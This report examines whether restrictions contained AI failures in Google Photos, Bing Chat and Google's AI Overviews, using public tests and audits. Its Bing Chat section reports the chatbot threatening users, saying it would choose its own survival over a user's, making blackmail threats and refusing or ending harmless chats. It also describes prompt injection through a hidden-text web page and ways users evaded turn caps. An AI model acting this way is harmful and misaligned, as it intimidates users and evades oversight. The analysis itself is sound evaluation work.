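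A lower error rate may not mean that the system has improved. Suppose that before the restriction, half of the answers were on risky topics, where 15% were wrong, and half were on ordinary topics, where 5% were wrong, so the overall error rate was 10%. If the company stops answering on the risky topics, the rate drops to 5%, even though the remaining answers are the same as before. To distinguish a restriction from a repair, testers need to run the same searches before and after, and count the searches that no longer get an answer separately from those that now get a correct one.

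The formula also gives every error the same weight. A wrong film date and advice to mix two dangerous chemicals each add one to the total, so a tester should keep a separate count of errors that could injure someone.

### Google Photos: a restriction that stayed

In 2015, Google released Photos, an app that labels the people, places and things in users' pictures. Within a couple of months Jacky Alciné, a software developer, found that it had labelled photos of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised, stopped the app from putting that label on anything, and promised to fix the problem.

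Wired tested the app with more than 40,000 animal images, according to The Guardian's *Google's solution to accidental algorithmic racism* (2018). The app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Google confirmed that it had removed the terms because of the 2015 incident and said that image labelling was "nowhere near perfect".

The New York Times tested the app again with 44 images for *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023). The app found cats and kangaroos, but no gorillas, chimpanzees, monkeys, baboons or orangutans. Wired had found baboons and orangutans in 2018, so Google may have widened the block since then, although the two tests used different pictures.

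By 2023 Google also gave a different reason, with a spokesman saying that the benefit of labelling apes and monkeys "does not outweigh the risk of harm". The 2018 explanation implied that the block could end once the technology improved, but this one could justify keeping it however good the technology became. Vicente Ordóñez, who studies computer vision at Rice University, speculated that Google and Apple could by then tell primates from people but did not want to risk their reputations on it.

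The five questions give a fairly clear result here. Two former employees told The New York Times that Google had trained the system on too few photos of Black people. Blocking a label does not fix that. Google said it had since diversified its image collections, which would address the cause, but it never let users see whether the change had worked.

The block completely covered the original failure, since an app that never uses the label "gorilla" cannot put it on a person. There is also no sign that users could switch the label back on. Both retests support calling the hazard "contained" for that label in Photos.

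The Guardian reported in 2018 that Cloud Vision, Google's image-recognition service for businesses, still identified gorillas, so the block in Photos did not extend to it. Kayser-Bril, in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, later tested the service on cartoon characters. It labelled a picture of characters with darker skin "Mammals" but did not give that label to a version with lighter skin. Darkening other characters' skin usually produced an animal label. A Google director called the result "unacceptable".

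The New York Times also reports that a Google home-security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, and that Google rushed to fix it before release. Nobody has shown that the block in Photos caused the failure in these other products. They may have had the same weakness all along, in which case "also present elsewhere" describes the failure more accurately than "displaced".

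The last question has no answer, because Google had not publicly loosened the block by the 2023 test. After eight years, outsiders still could not tell whether the company had fixed the underlying problem.

There is a serious case for Google's block. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, told The New York Times that she had supported removing the label "at least for a while". She argued that few people need an app to find gorillas, and that one repeat of the mistake could do a great deal of harm. The Conversation's *Google's algorithms discriminate against women and people of colour* accepts that switching off a function may be fine in the short term, but argues that over time it makes the internet less useful and welcoming for the people the technology fails. The block protected Black users from one insult, but gave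 them no assurance that the system had become any better at recognising them.

The 2023 result may no longer hold. In September 2024, Google announced a new version of Photos search that may handle these words differently (Aspinall, 2024, *Improved search in Google Photos*). Until someone repeats the test, an entry can describe the block only as it was in 2023.

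## What the Bing Chat limits contained

Google had not publicly loosened its block on ape labels by 2023, but Microsoft raised Bing Chat's turn cap repeatedly within four months. Users had also published enough of their Bing Chat conversations to allow a check of Microsoft's explanation. Bing Chat is therefore the better case for the five questions, though Microsoft never released the failure rates needed to answer them conclusively.

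### Counting the turns

Microsoft blamed Bing Chat's hostile replies on sessions of 15 or more questions, then capped sessions at 5 turns. If length was the main cause, most of the published conversations should have turned hostile late in the session.

In *Bing*, Willison (2023) reproduces several of them, including one of Marvin von Hagen's. Von Hagen gave his name and asked what the chatbot knew about him, what it honestly thought of him, and whether protecting its rules from him mattered more than not harming him. The chatbot searched the web for his name and for "Bing Chat". It then called him a potential threat, said its rules mattered more than not harming him, and warned that it would report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again. This is the first reply shown, and his message began with "Hey!" and an introduction, so it probably opened the session, in which case even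 a cap of one turn would not have prevented the chatbot's threat.

He seems to have received threats more than once. Time quotes a reply worded differently from the one Willison reproduced. Von Hagen's own tweet (marvinvonhagen, 2023) has a line found in neither version, in which the chatbot wrote that it would "probably" choose its own survival over his. The count of one turn applies only to Willison's version.

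The quarrel over the Avatar film took longer. Willison describes the first three turns and then gives highlights. In the turns he includes, the chatbot suggested on the fifth that the user might be "confused or mistaken", complained on the eighth that the user was wasting its time, and issued its ultimatum on the twelfth. The real turn numbers are probably higher, because the user at one point responds to a claim that the highlights leave out. A cap of five turns would have prevented the insults and most of the argument.

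Reddit user yaosio asked whether Bing Chat remembered their previous session. Bing Chat claimed that it did, but produced a blank box. On the third turn it wrote that it did not know what to do or how to fix the problem, and on the fifth it asked why it had to be Bing Search. These replies were distressed rather than hostile, but Microsoft is very unlikely to have intended them. The published exchange is five turns long, so the five-turn cap would have allowed all of it.

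Another Reddit user, mirobin, asked the chatbot whether it was vulnerable to prompt injection, a technique in which a user's text overrides the developer's instructions. When it denied this, mirobin told it to read an Ars Technica article about a student who had used the technique. *AI-powered Bing Chat loses its mind when fed Ars Technica article* (Edwards, 2023) reports that the chatbot became "very hostile" and eventually ended the chat. This exchange needs only two messages from the user, so the hostility may have begun on the second turn.

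When mirobin repeated the experiment, the replies were more civil. Edwards had two other people try similar prompts, and the chatbot again rejected the article. It grew more defensive when users presented evidence that the article was reliable, and at one point called the article a hoax by someone who wanted to harm the chatbot. Further argument made the replies worse, which is consistent with Microsoft's explanation, but the problems had already started.

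Reports of several other conversations don't give a usable count of turns. Fortune (2023) reports that Kevin Roose's lasted two hours. It also reports that in another, the chatbot wrote that it felt "betrayed and angry" when a user who had asked several questions turned out to be a journalist. *Is Bing too belligerent?*, by O'Brien of the Associated Press, reports that the chatbot also insulted people's looks and made comparisons to Hitler.

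| Exchange | First bad reply | Turn | Would a cap of 5 have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Hagen asks about himself | Threat to report him | 1 | No |
| A user links to Willison's post | False claim that Willison invented the conversation | 1 | No |
| mirobin has it read about itself | Hostility, by mirobin's account | 2 or soon after | Probably not |
| yaosio asks about its memory | Distress | 3 | No |
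| Avatar film | Suggestion that the user is confused, then insults | at least 5, then at least 8 | Yes for the insults |
| Roose | Declarations of love | unknown, in a two-hour chat | Very probably |
| Journalist reveals their job | Anger | unknown, after "several questions" | Unclear |
| Seth Lazar; The Verge | Blackmail threats; claims of spying | unknown | Unclear |

Only one of the five exchanges with a turn count clearly supports the cap. Roose's probably does too, because it lasted two hours, and five turns in that time would mean one message every 24 minutes. None of the five shows the first bad reply at turn 15 or later.

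The published exchanges are a small and skewed sample. People who publish conversations with a chatbot have often been trying to provoke it, and a screenshot may begin halfway through a session. Microsoft could also see its own logs, where most hostile replies may have come late in a session. The published exchanges show that Bing Chat could give a hostile reply without a long session, but not how often length was the cause.

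### What the chatbot read about itself

A short conversation can still give the model a lot of text. When Bing Chat searched the web, the results became part of the model's input along with the user's message. Under the leaked rules that Willison reprints, Bing Chat had to search whenever a user wanted information, and could run up to three searches in a single turn.

Von Hagen had tweeted about those rules, and the reply mentioned his tweets. The model therefore had a record of his attempt to expose it before he typed a second message. The turn cap counted users' messages but didn't limit text from web pages. The system could also retrieve the same pages again after the session was cleared.

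Press coverage could make this worse, because a hostile reply could lead to an article that the system could then find and use as input for another hostile reply. GeekWire describes an exchange in which Bing Chat disputed The Verge's report that it had claimed to spy on Microsoft employees. It called the publication unreliable, but when someone reminded it of a screenshot, it said it had been joking. Harrison Dupré's *Bing AI Flies Into Unhinged Rage at Journalist* reports that the chatbot became hostile about Edwards after he published his article, and that one reply called him "the culprit and the enemy".

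This explanation applies to a narrow set of conversations, because most people had no reason to ask about the chatbot or the journalists who covered it. But that set includes many of the notorious conversations, and Mikhail Parakhin's remark that Bing Chat "hallucinates wildly" about itself fits those better than the explanation based on length does.

Outsiders guessed at other possible causes, which would operate from the first turn and which a turn cap would not fix. Edwards points to the rule that Sydney's reasoning should be "rigorous, intelligent, and defensible", which may have encouraged it to argue. The post *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* suggests poor fine-tuning, the additional training that shapes how a model behaves. Willison suspected that Microsoft had relied on written instructions where OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on human ratings of its answers.

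Willison also thought a long conversation might push the rules out of the limited amount of text that a model can take in. If he was right, a low cap would prevent this, but so would the larger context size that Parakhin promised for the following week.

### Refusals, abrupt endings and restarts

Once the cap was in place, users also began getting the refusals described earlier. Willison noted them that same day, and the American public broadcaster NPR reported that the chatbot was refusing to answer many questions.

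By April, Microsoft was trying to reduce these refusals. OnMSFT's *With latest update, Bing Chat should refuse to engage less often* (2023) reports that Parakhin announced a two-stage update to the chatbot's instructions. The first stage would reduce refusals to create things such as computer code, and the second would reduce "disengagements". One Reddit user took this to mean that the chatbot would stop ending conversations "at the slightest provocation", and complained that about half of their attempts at logic puzzles ended that way. Microsoft had also tried to reduce unexplained refusals with an update about a month earlier.

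Because these abrupt endings could happen on any turn, they could have prevented hostile exchanges that the turn cap missed. They also make it harder to judge the cap's effect, because if Bing Chat ended an argument on the third turn, nobody would find out what it would have written on the fourth.

Users could get around the session limit by starting a new session, which took one click. Before the limit existed, mirobin had spent about an hour restarting sessions and rewriting the opening messages based on the chatbot's earlier reactions, until it read the Ars Technica article calmly. Someone could use the same method to provoke hostility. The daily limit constrained this method more than the session limit did, because 50 turns a day allowed either ten full sessions or 50 one-turn attempts.

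Users could also restore much of an earlier conversation in a single turn by pasting a saved copy into a new session. At the end of mirobin's long chat, Bing Chat suggested copying the conversation into a document to preserve it.

In 2023 Wired reported that an entrepreneur, Cristiano Giardina, had built a web page with hidden text that brought back the Sydney persona when Bing Chat read it. The cap did not address this either. These examples show that people could evade the limits, but not how many did. Microsoft's count of turns would not distinguish someone continuing an old argument from someone asking about a new topic.

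### Did the hostility return as the cap rose?

By late March Microsoft had raised the session limit to 20 turns, so users could again hold conversations as long as the ones it had blamed for Bing Chat's hostile replies. If the cap alone had been preventing those replies, they should have started to reappear.

No wave of published threats like February's seems to have followed. In April, complaints were mostly that the chatbot was too quick to end conversations, and some users wrote that Microsoft had "lobotomized" it. In May, Microsoft removed the waiting list and reported more than half a billion chats in the product's first 90 days.

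With that many chats, the lack of public reports also proves little. If one chat in a million had turned hostile, there would have been about 500 hostile chats, and most people who have an odd conversation do not send it to a newspaper. The story was also no longer new. In February, Microsoft's Yusuf Mehdi had told public radio that there were "literally a handful" of bad examples, but a count of the examples known to the press or the company does not give a failure rate.

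It is even harder to attribute the quiet that followed to the cap. Microsoft planned to introduce response tagging and a larger context size on 23 February, six days after it imposed the limit. If these changes arrived on time, the cap was in place without them for less than a week, and during that week the chatbot was already refusing to discuss itself. By the time the limit reached 20, Microsoft had also reported making the chatbot less defensive and had given users a choice of tones.

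The original cap can't explain why reports of hostile replies remained few in late March, because it was no longer in place. The repairs may have worked, or refusals and abrupt endings may have stopped conversations before they went wrong. Hostile replies may also have continued at a low rate and attracted less attention. Microsoft could have distinguished between these explanations by switching off the refusals for its own testers and repeating the February conversations at several lengths, but it did not publish such a test.

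Microsoft's public statements did not present the cap as protection against threats. In its 21 February post, the company mentioned only confusion in long sessions and wrote that it wanted to restore longer chats "responsibly". It did not say what failure rate would justify an increase. The May announcement's passage on responsible AI covers misinformation, content blocking, data safety and harmful or discriminatory content, but not turn limits.

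In its May announcement, Microsoft also promised features that could weaken a session cap. Users would soon be able to return to old chats, and the company was exploring ways to carry context from one chat into another. A reopened chat would still be capped if it kept its turn count. Carrying context into a new chat is riskier, because the count could restart while some of the earlier text remained.

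### Copilot in February 2024

Microsoft renamed Bing Chat "Copilot" in November 2023. Three months later, users were again publishing hostile replies from the chatbot. The OECD's monitor recorded one, a dismissive answer to a person with post-traumatic stress disorder, and Futurism reported others in which Copilot called itself SupremacyAGI and demanded worship.

Some of the prompts that circulated could trigger these replies with a single opening message, so a limit on session length would not have stopped them. Microsoft blamed prompts designed to bypass its safety systems and said it had strengthened its filters. Colin Fraser, a data scientist who received a reply suggesting self-harm, denied using any such trick, according to Bloomberg.

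The episodes show that a related product could still produce hostile replies in short exchanges. They don't show that the cause of the 2023 threats had survived for a year, because the models and instructions had changed, and the large amount of text about Sydney online by then could have influenced a newer model. They also don't show that Microsoft's turn cap had displaced the failure into short exchanges.

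### Long conversations after Bing Chat

Microsoft may have exaggerated how much length mattered in its most embarrassing cases, but later research suggests it had identified a real weakness. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi, Zhou and Neville (2025) tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. They split complete instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing code and solving maths problems, into pieces, and a simulated user revealed one piece per turn.

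On average, the models scored 39% lower when an instruction was split across several messages than when they received it all at once. Splitting an instruction also changes its wording, so the researchers ran a version with all the pieces in a single message. The models kept about 95% of their original performance, so the wording explained little of the drop. Most of the drop came from unreliability, meaning that the same model could do well in one attempt and badly in the next. Models often guessed at a solution early and kept to it even after the user supplied information that contradicted it.

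This resembles the Avatar quarrel, in which the chatbot settled on the wrong year and defended it. But the study measured wrong answers, not threats, and it found a drop in performance even in conversations of two turns, so the same failure could still occur under a cap of five. Clearing the conversation is a better remedy if the user then puts everything relevant into one message.

The research on drift described earlier is closer to Bing Chat's problem because it concerns how a model behaves more than whether its answers are right. It found drift in as few as eight rounds, and much more on some topics than on others.

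OpenAI reported a similar problem in ChatGPT in August 2025. In *Helping people when they need it most*, it wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly direct someone to a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that violated its safeguards. The company did not say how often this happened or how many turns it took for the problem to begin. Still, the admission went against OpenAI's interests, and the company knew more about its conversations than any outsider.

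Companies have since tried several ways to limit sessions:

- **Break reminders.** In August 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would suggest a break during long sessions. A user can ignore the suggestion, so it belongs with warnings at the bottom of the hierarchy of controls.
- **Time limits for minors.** In October 2025 the chatbot company Character.AI announced a limit of two hours a day on open-ended chats for users under 18, as a step towards ending such chats for them by 25 November. The first measure restricts a feature, and the second withdraws it from one group of users.
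- **Models that can end a chat.** In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic gave two of its Claude models the ability to end a conversation in rare cases of persistent abuse. Anthropic presented this mainly as a precaution for the model's own possible welfare. The user can start another chat immediately.

Unlike a turn cap, reminders respond to time spent, Character.AI's limits depend on the user's age, and Claude's ability to end a conversation depends on what the user has written. Claude's ability is the closest of these to Bing Chat's "disengagements", and it could fail in the same way if the model ended harmless conversations too readily.

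### Verdicts on the turn cap

| Question | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did it act on the stated cause? | Yes for confusion in long sessions, but not for web results or a hostile opening message | High |
| Did it cover the known conditions? | Partly, since it would have missed most of the exchanges with a usable turn count | Moderate, because the sample is small and skewed |
| Could users get round it? | Yes, by restarting or pasting in old text, though nobody knows how often they did | High |
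| Did the failure move elsewhere? | Refusals and abrupt endings became a new problem, but nothing links the cap to Copilot's later replies | Low |
| Did the failure return when Microsoft loosened it? | Not visibly by spring 2023, and the other changes prevent any clear credit to the cap | Low |

The label "contained at a cap of 5 turns, 17–21 February 2023" is fair for hostility that took more than five turns to develop, because users could not reach a sixth turn without starting again, and they would usually have left the earlier text behind. It does not cover threats on the first turn, which the cap could not prevent. After 25 March, when the cap allowed 20 turns, the right label for the hazard as a whole is "hidden", because Microsoft published nothing to show whether it had repaired the chatbot or was stopping hostile conversations in some other way.

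## What the AI Overviews fixes contained

Anyone can repeat a Google search, so outsiders have kept testing AI Overviews since May 2024 without Google's cooperation. Several of the wrong answers they have found are evidence of how well one of the changes Google announced that month has worked.

### The glue advice of June 2024

Google stopped showing Overviews on the searches that had first produced the glue advice, as 9to5Google reported. By 12 June, less than two weeks after Google's post, a differently worded search had produced the advice again, as developer Colin McMillen pointed out on Bluesky.

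In the recurrence described earlier, an Overview cited Business Insider instead of Reddit. Android Authority's *Google's AI eats its own words, recommends adding glue to pizza again* (2024) also traced the new answer to news reports of the first failure. Google's limit on forum posts did not apply to news sites.

The failure had therefore moved from a kind of source that Google had restricted to one that it had not. This also suggests that Google had not fixed how the system reads web pages, and that the system still confused an article quoting bad advice to make fun of it with one recommending it.

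The new search was less dangerous than the original one, because someone who asks how much glue to put on a pizza has probably already heard the joke. The original search was how to stop the cheese sliding off, which anyone might ask.

Google seems to have responded by narrowing the feature again, since Fortune's reporters got no Overview when they tried the glue searches. A Google spokesperson told Fortune the company was still refining "when and how we show AI Overviews". A fair entry would be "contained for the searches that Fortune tried, June 2024". Roytburg also describes a feedback loop: every article about a bad answer gives the system another page to draw on. Bing Chat had a similar problem when it searched the web for news about itself.

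### Invented sayings and a planted joke

Google built its detection of nonsensical queries to stop Overviews from appearing for questions like the one about eating rocks. In April 2025, people found that they could make up a saying, search for it with the word "meaning", and get an Overview that explained it as if it were an old proverb. One popular example was "You can't lick a badger twice". These searches could do little harm, but they were a good test of the fix. The sayings had no source, so the limits on satire and forum posts didn't help, and Google had to recognise the search itself as nonsense.

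Another experiment tested the limit on satire. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a New York Times article from April 2026, describes a joke blog post by Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast. Lily Ray, who works on AI search at the marketing agency Amsive, had argued that people could get Google to present them as experts just by writing a blog post that said they were. Germain's post ranked the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and claimed to have won a South Dakota championship that does not exist. A day later he searched for the best hot-dog-eating tech journalists, and Google's answer put him at the top and cited the championship.

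As with the rocks answer, the search was a rare one and the joke was not on a known humour site.

Ned Adriance, a Google spokesperson, replied that most such examples are "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do", and that Google's protections block the overwhelming majority of spam. That is a fair description of the hot dog search, but someone who wants to look like a leading financial adviser could plant a page on a subject that people do search for. Competing pages might make this harder.

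### Health answers in January 2026

In January 2026, The Guardian published an investigation into misleading medical advice in AI Overviews. In one case, Google advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. The Guardian found that this was the opposite of the right advice and could increase patients' risk of dying (quoted in Terrence O'Brien, *Google pulls alarming dangerous medical ai overviews*, The Verge, 2026).

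Another case involved blood tests for liver disease. Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm* describes ranges of numbers that could falsely reassure patients. The answers did not explain that normal results vary with age, sex and ethnicity, according to Android Authority. A person with serious liver disease could wrongly conclude from the range that their result was normal and not go back to the doctor.

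Gregory (2026), in *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm*, reported in The Guardian that Google had removed some of the summaries. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026) names two searches that had lost their Overviews:

- "what is the normal range for liver blood tests"
- "what is the normal range for liver function tests"

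Two days after The Guardian's report, Gizmodo tried both searches and got no Overview. But slightly reworded searches could still produce one, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*. A Google spokesperson said the company does not comment on individual removals but acts when summaries lack context or fall short of its policies.

Google had also removed individual answers in May 2024. For health searches, the weakness of this approach is that patients can't know which wordings Google has blocked. It is less clear whether Google removed the pancreatic cancer answer. O'Brien wrote that the results appeared to be gone, but the two searches Gizmodo checked were both about liver tests.

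*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that Google filters some health answers before anyone sees them. The audit covered 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care, searched in April 2025. Overviews appeared for 1,272 of them (84%). For another 157, the code of the results page contained an Overview that users could not see, so Google had hidden about 11% of the Overviews it generated for these questions.

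Of the hidden answers, 16% had little to do with the question, compared with about 1% of the visible ones. Many of the hidden answers contained anti-vaccination or anti-abortion material. This is good evidence that a restriction keeps bad answers from users, but it doesn't show whether Google added the restriction in May 2024.

Hu and colleagues were less impressed by the answers that Google did show. Only 11% advised consulting a health professional, although the researchers accept that there is no agreed standard for which questions need this advice. They also compared Overviews with featured snippets in the 322 cases where both appeared, and found that about a third of the pairs were inconsistent, for example because they gave different numbers or attached different conditions to the same advice. Google claimed in 2024 that the two features are equally accurate, but that is not very reassuring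 when they disagree this often.

### How often Overviews appear

Overviews became rarer after May 2024, but this didn't last. Semrush, a company that sells search-marketing tools, checked more than 10 million search terms during 2025. The share that triggered an Overview rose from 6.49% in January to 24.61% in July, then fell to 15.69% in November. Search Engine Land, citing the same research, reports 13.14% for US desktop searches in March.

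A second company, Serpstat, found an even steeper rise in the rate, from 0.01% to 27.46% in a year, in its sample of one billion terms (Hordiienko, 2025, *Year in Search*). A third study, published in November 2025 and summarised by Brandon Himpfen, found Overviews on about a fifth of 146 million results pages.

Academic researchers have used smaller samples. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) tried 5,000 real users' searches in December 2025 and got an Overview for just over half. They got one for 8.1% of a separate set of trending searches. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* also used trending searches.

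| Source | Period | Searches | Trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semrush | January 2025 | over 10 million terms | 6.49% |
| Semrush | July 2025 | same study | 24.61% |
| Semrush | November 2025 | same study | 15.69% |
| Hordiienko | end of a one-year series, 2025 | 1 billion terms | 27.46% |
| Himpfen | published November 2025 | 146 million results pages | 20.5% |
| Grossman and colleagues | December 2025 | 5,000 real users' searches | 51.5% |
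| *Measuring Google AI Overviews* | March–April 2026 | 55,393 trending searches | 13.7% |

The figures differ so much mainly because they are based on different sets of searches. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, 64.7% of searches phrased as questions got an Overview, compared with 9.5% of other searches. Questions made up only about 8% of the sample, and just over half of the searches were about sports. If half of the sample had been questions and the two rates had stayed the same, the overall figure would have been about 37% instead of 13.7%.

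The countries sampled also affect these figures. Serpstat's starting figure of 0.01% is far below the 12.47% that SE Ranking found for its terms in the United States in August 2024. Serpstat may have included countries that Google had not yet reached. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) ran 24,000 queries in 243 countries and found that Overviews had spread from 7 countries in 2024 to 229 in 2025. That expansion alone could raise a worldwide average without any change for American users, but exposure also grew by an average of 67% in the original seven countries.

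These series can't be combined with the 2024 trackers, because each uses its own list of searches. For example, the difference between SE Ranking's 12.47% in August 2024 and Semrush's 6.49% the following January doesn't show that the rate halved. Comparisons within one series are safer, and Semrush's November figure is 2.4 times its January one.

AI Overviews grew to over 2 billion monthly users by July 2025 and later to 2.5 billion. The range of searches with Overviews also widened. According to Search Engine Land, the commercial share of these searches rose from 6.28% to 8.69% between January and March 2025.

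The evidence on sensitive topics is mixed. *The Rise of AI Search* found Overviews on only 1% of Covid queries in 2024, which suggests a tight restriction at the time. By 2026, *Does the Citation Matter?* found them on 96.4% of detailed health questions, while *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found them on 26.6% of trending health searches. The gap is wider for politics, from 7.5% of trending searches in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* to 93.8% of the queries that Grossman and colleagues tried. Whatever limits Google applies to these topics, they don't reliably keep Overviews off detailed questions.

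### How many answers are wrong

The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI startup, to test the accuracy of AI Overviews. Oumi used SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions with known answers, and had another AI model mark Google's responses. It tested 4,326 searches twice. In October 2025, when Google used its Gemini 2 model for the most complex questions, 85% of the answers were correct. In February 2026, after an upgrade to Gemini 3, 91% were correct.

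Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and does not reflect what people search for. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, answers the first objection by noting that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on Google's corrected version differ by no more than about 3%. The second objection is harder to dismiss, because many everyday searches are easier than SimpleQA's questions, while others ask for advice and have no single correct answer. Oumi sells tools for building AI models, including tools like those it used in the study, so it benefits from the publicity.

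The improvement between the two tests is more useful than either score, because Oumi used the same questions both times. Google appears to have made the answers more accurate by upgrading the model. But the upgrade came well over a year after the scandal, so the changes of May 2024 don't explain the improvement.

The New York Times estimated from these results that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That estimate depends heavily on the share of searches that produce an Overview, which the article doesn't state. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour. If every search produced an Overview and 9% of them were wrong, there would be 51 million wrong answers an hour. At Semrush's rate of 15.69%, there would be 8 million, and at the 51.5% that Grossman and colleagues found, about 26 million. All three figures also assume that Overviews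 are wrong as often on ordinary searches as on SimpleQA questions.

Users may be seeing more wrong answers even with better accuracy. By Semrush's rates, Google showed about 65 Overviews per 1,000 searches in January 2025 and 157 in November. If 15% were wrong in January and 9% in November, the number of wrong answers would have risen from about 10 to 14 per 1,000 searches. This is only an illustration, because it combines two unrelated samples and applies Oumi's error rates to different months. Nobody has a comparable error rate from May 2024, so nobody can calculate whether Google now shows more wrong answers than before it narrowed the feature.

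### Wrong answers and unsupported ones

A correct answer can still cite pages that don't support it, so Oumi measured support separately. It could check the citations for 1,609 of the answers from February 2026:

- 39% were correct and fully supported by the cited sources.
- 52% were correct but included at least one unsupported claim.
- 9% were incorrect.

This standard is strict because one unsupported claim puts a correct answer in the second group. Of the individual claims, 67% had support.

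The New York Times also reported that the share of correct answers that a reader could not confirm from the links rose from 37% to 56% after the upgrade to Gemini 3. The comparison covers only the 158 questions for which Oumi could get usable answers and citations both times. In Webb's breakdown, those percentages are shares of all 158 answers, including incorrect ones. Among correct answers alone, the unsupported share rose from about 42% to 60%.

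*Measuring Google AI Overviews* found a much lower rate of unsupported claims, 11%. Its trending searches were probably easier than SimpleQA's questions, and it compared each claim with the full text of all the readable pages the Overview cited, while Oumi used only the passages that Google's links pointed to. The 11% may be too high, because the researchers didn't collect text from social media and video sites. If those sites supported every claim marked unsupported in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%.

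Some Overviews contradicted a page they cited, the kind of error that Google's algorithm changes for misread pages should have reduced. In a 2026 case, an Overview said the Artemis II spacecraft would orbit the Moon, but the cited page explained that it would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. The Miami Herald reprint describes another Overview that said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, even though Google linked to a list of members that included him.

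Few people are likely to notice such errors. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) tracked the browsing of a representative panel of 900 people in the United States for a month. When a search produced an Overview, they clicked on fewer links and were more likely to end their browsing session.

### Whether limiting sources helps

Some evidence suggests that Google still limits user-generated content in Overviews. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, 14.2% of the pages that Overviews cited came from platforms such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, compared with 49.9% of first-page results. Reddit accounted for 0.87% of citations.

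Oumi's results look less favourable. Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most cited sources in its test. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google gave the wrong year and cited a Facebook page that did not mention the date, a travel blog, and a Wikipedia page that contradicted itself. However, wrong Overviews cited Facebook only slightly more often (7%) than correct ones (5%), so removing Facebook would probably not have prevented many of the errors.

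*Does the Citation Matter?* raises a more basic doubt about limits on sources. In September 2026, its researchers asked Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. An AI model graded the Overviews against those criteria. Overviews whose citations better supported their claims did not score higher for accuracy and completeness. Those without citations scored 40.4%, about the same as the 39.2% for those with citations.

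The researchers suggest that the model may rely mainly on its training, or may find pages to cite only after writing the answer. These explanations are close to Rich Sanger's reading of Google's patent, but the study can't show whether either is right.

Publishers could also change which sources Overviews use. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* reports that the European Commission and Britain's competition regulator have both targeted the feature, amid complaints that it takes traffic and revenue from the websites it uses. These disputes could affect the accuracy of Overviews, though that isn't their main subject. Grossman and colleagues found that Overviews were less likely to cite websites that block Google's AI crawler, and that reputable publishers often block it. If more of them do, Google might end up with worse sources.

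### What the 2026 health audit found

The same HealthBench study has the most detailed results on health answers. The Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy, but only 21.6% for completeness. Most of the accuracy points they lost were for omissions, like those in the liver test answers.

For 2,065 of the questions that produced an Overview, the physicians had named false or potentially harmful claims that an answer should avoid. The Overview made at least one of those claims 22.2% of the time. Of the Overviews that were checked more generally for factual errors, 93.4% passed. Neither figure measures how often Overviews are wrong or dangerous across all health searches.

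The sources often failed to support the answers as well. An automated checker found support for 47.1% of the statements it could compare with a cited page. The researchers then checked 100 statements by hand and found that the checker was too strict. It recognised 76.1% of the supported statements and 90.9% of the unsupported ones. They corrected for this as follows:

corrected rate = (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) ÷ (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.567

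Their best estimate is therefore 56.7%, with a range of roughly 45% to 69%. By contrast, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that sources supported 94.8% of claims in health answers. It covered only 74 health Overviews, all from trending searches, and counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the Overview backed it, whereas the HealthBench researchers accepted only the pages attached to the particular statement.

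Google's objection to Oumi's questions could apply here too. HealthBench's questions are meant for chatbots and, with a median of 31 words, are longer than typical searches. Its criteria also favour longer answers than an Overview usually gives. But for single questions of 44 words or fewer, the combined score for accuracy and completeness was 39.6%, almost the same as the 39.3% for the full set.

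The researchers want Google to turn Overviews off for health questions that are too complex or risky. This would be a stronger restriction than blocking two phrases about liver tests. However, on 413 questions about possible emergencies, the Overviews recommended care with appropriate urgency 94.9% of the time. Turning them off would remove that advice unless Google replaced it with a fixed message telling people to seek medical help.

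### Verdicts on the May 2024 changes

| Change | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Better detection of nonsensical queries | Explanations of invented sayings in 2025 | Unknown, with known gaps |
| Less satire and humour | Germain's planted joke | Unknown, with known gaps |
| Less user-generated content | Fewer Reddit citations in June 2024, but glue advice from a news site | Contained for Reddit in June 2024; displaced in the glue case; unknown since |
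| Limits where Overviews were less helpful | Trigger rate fell in June 2024 and grew during 2025 | Contained in June 2024; unknown since |
| Further limits for health | Overviews on most detailed health questions, some with harmful advice | Not contained by 2026 |
| Removal of single answers | Reworded liver searches still produced Overviews | Contained only for the exact searches removed |
| Algorithm changes for misread pages | Answers that contradicted their own sources in 2026 | Not repaired in general; unknown for the Obama answer |

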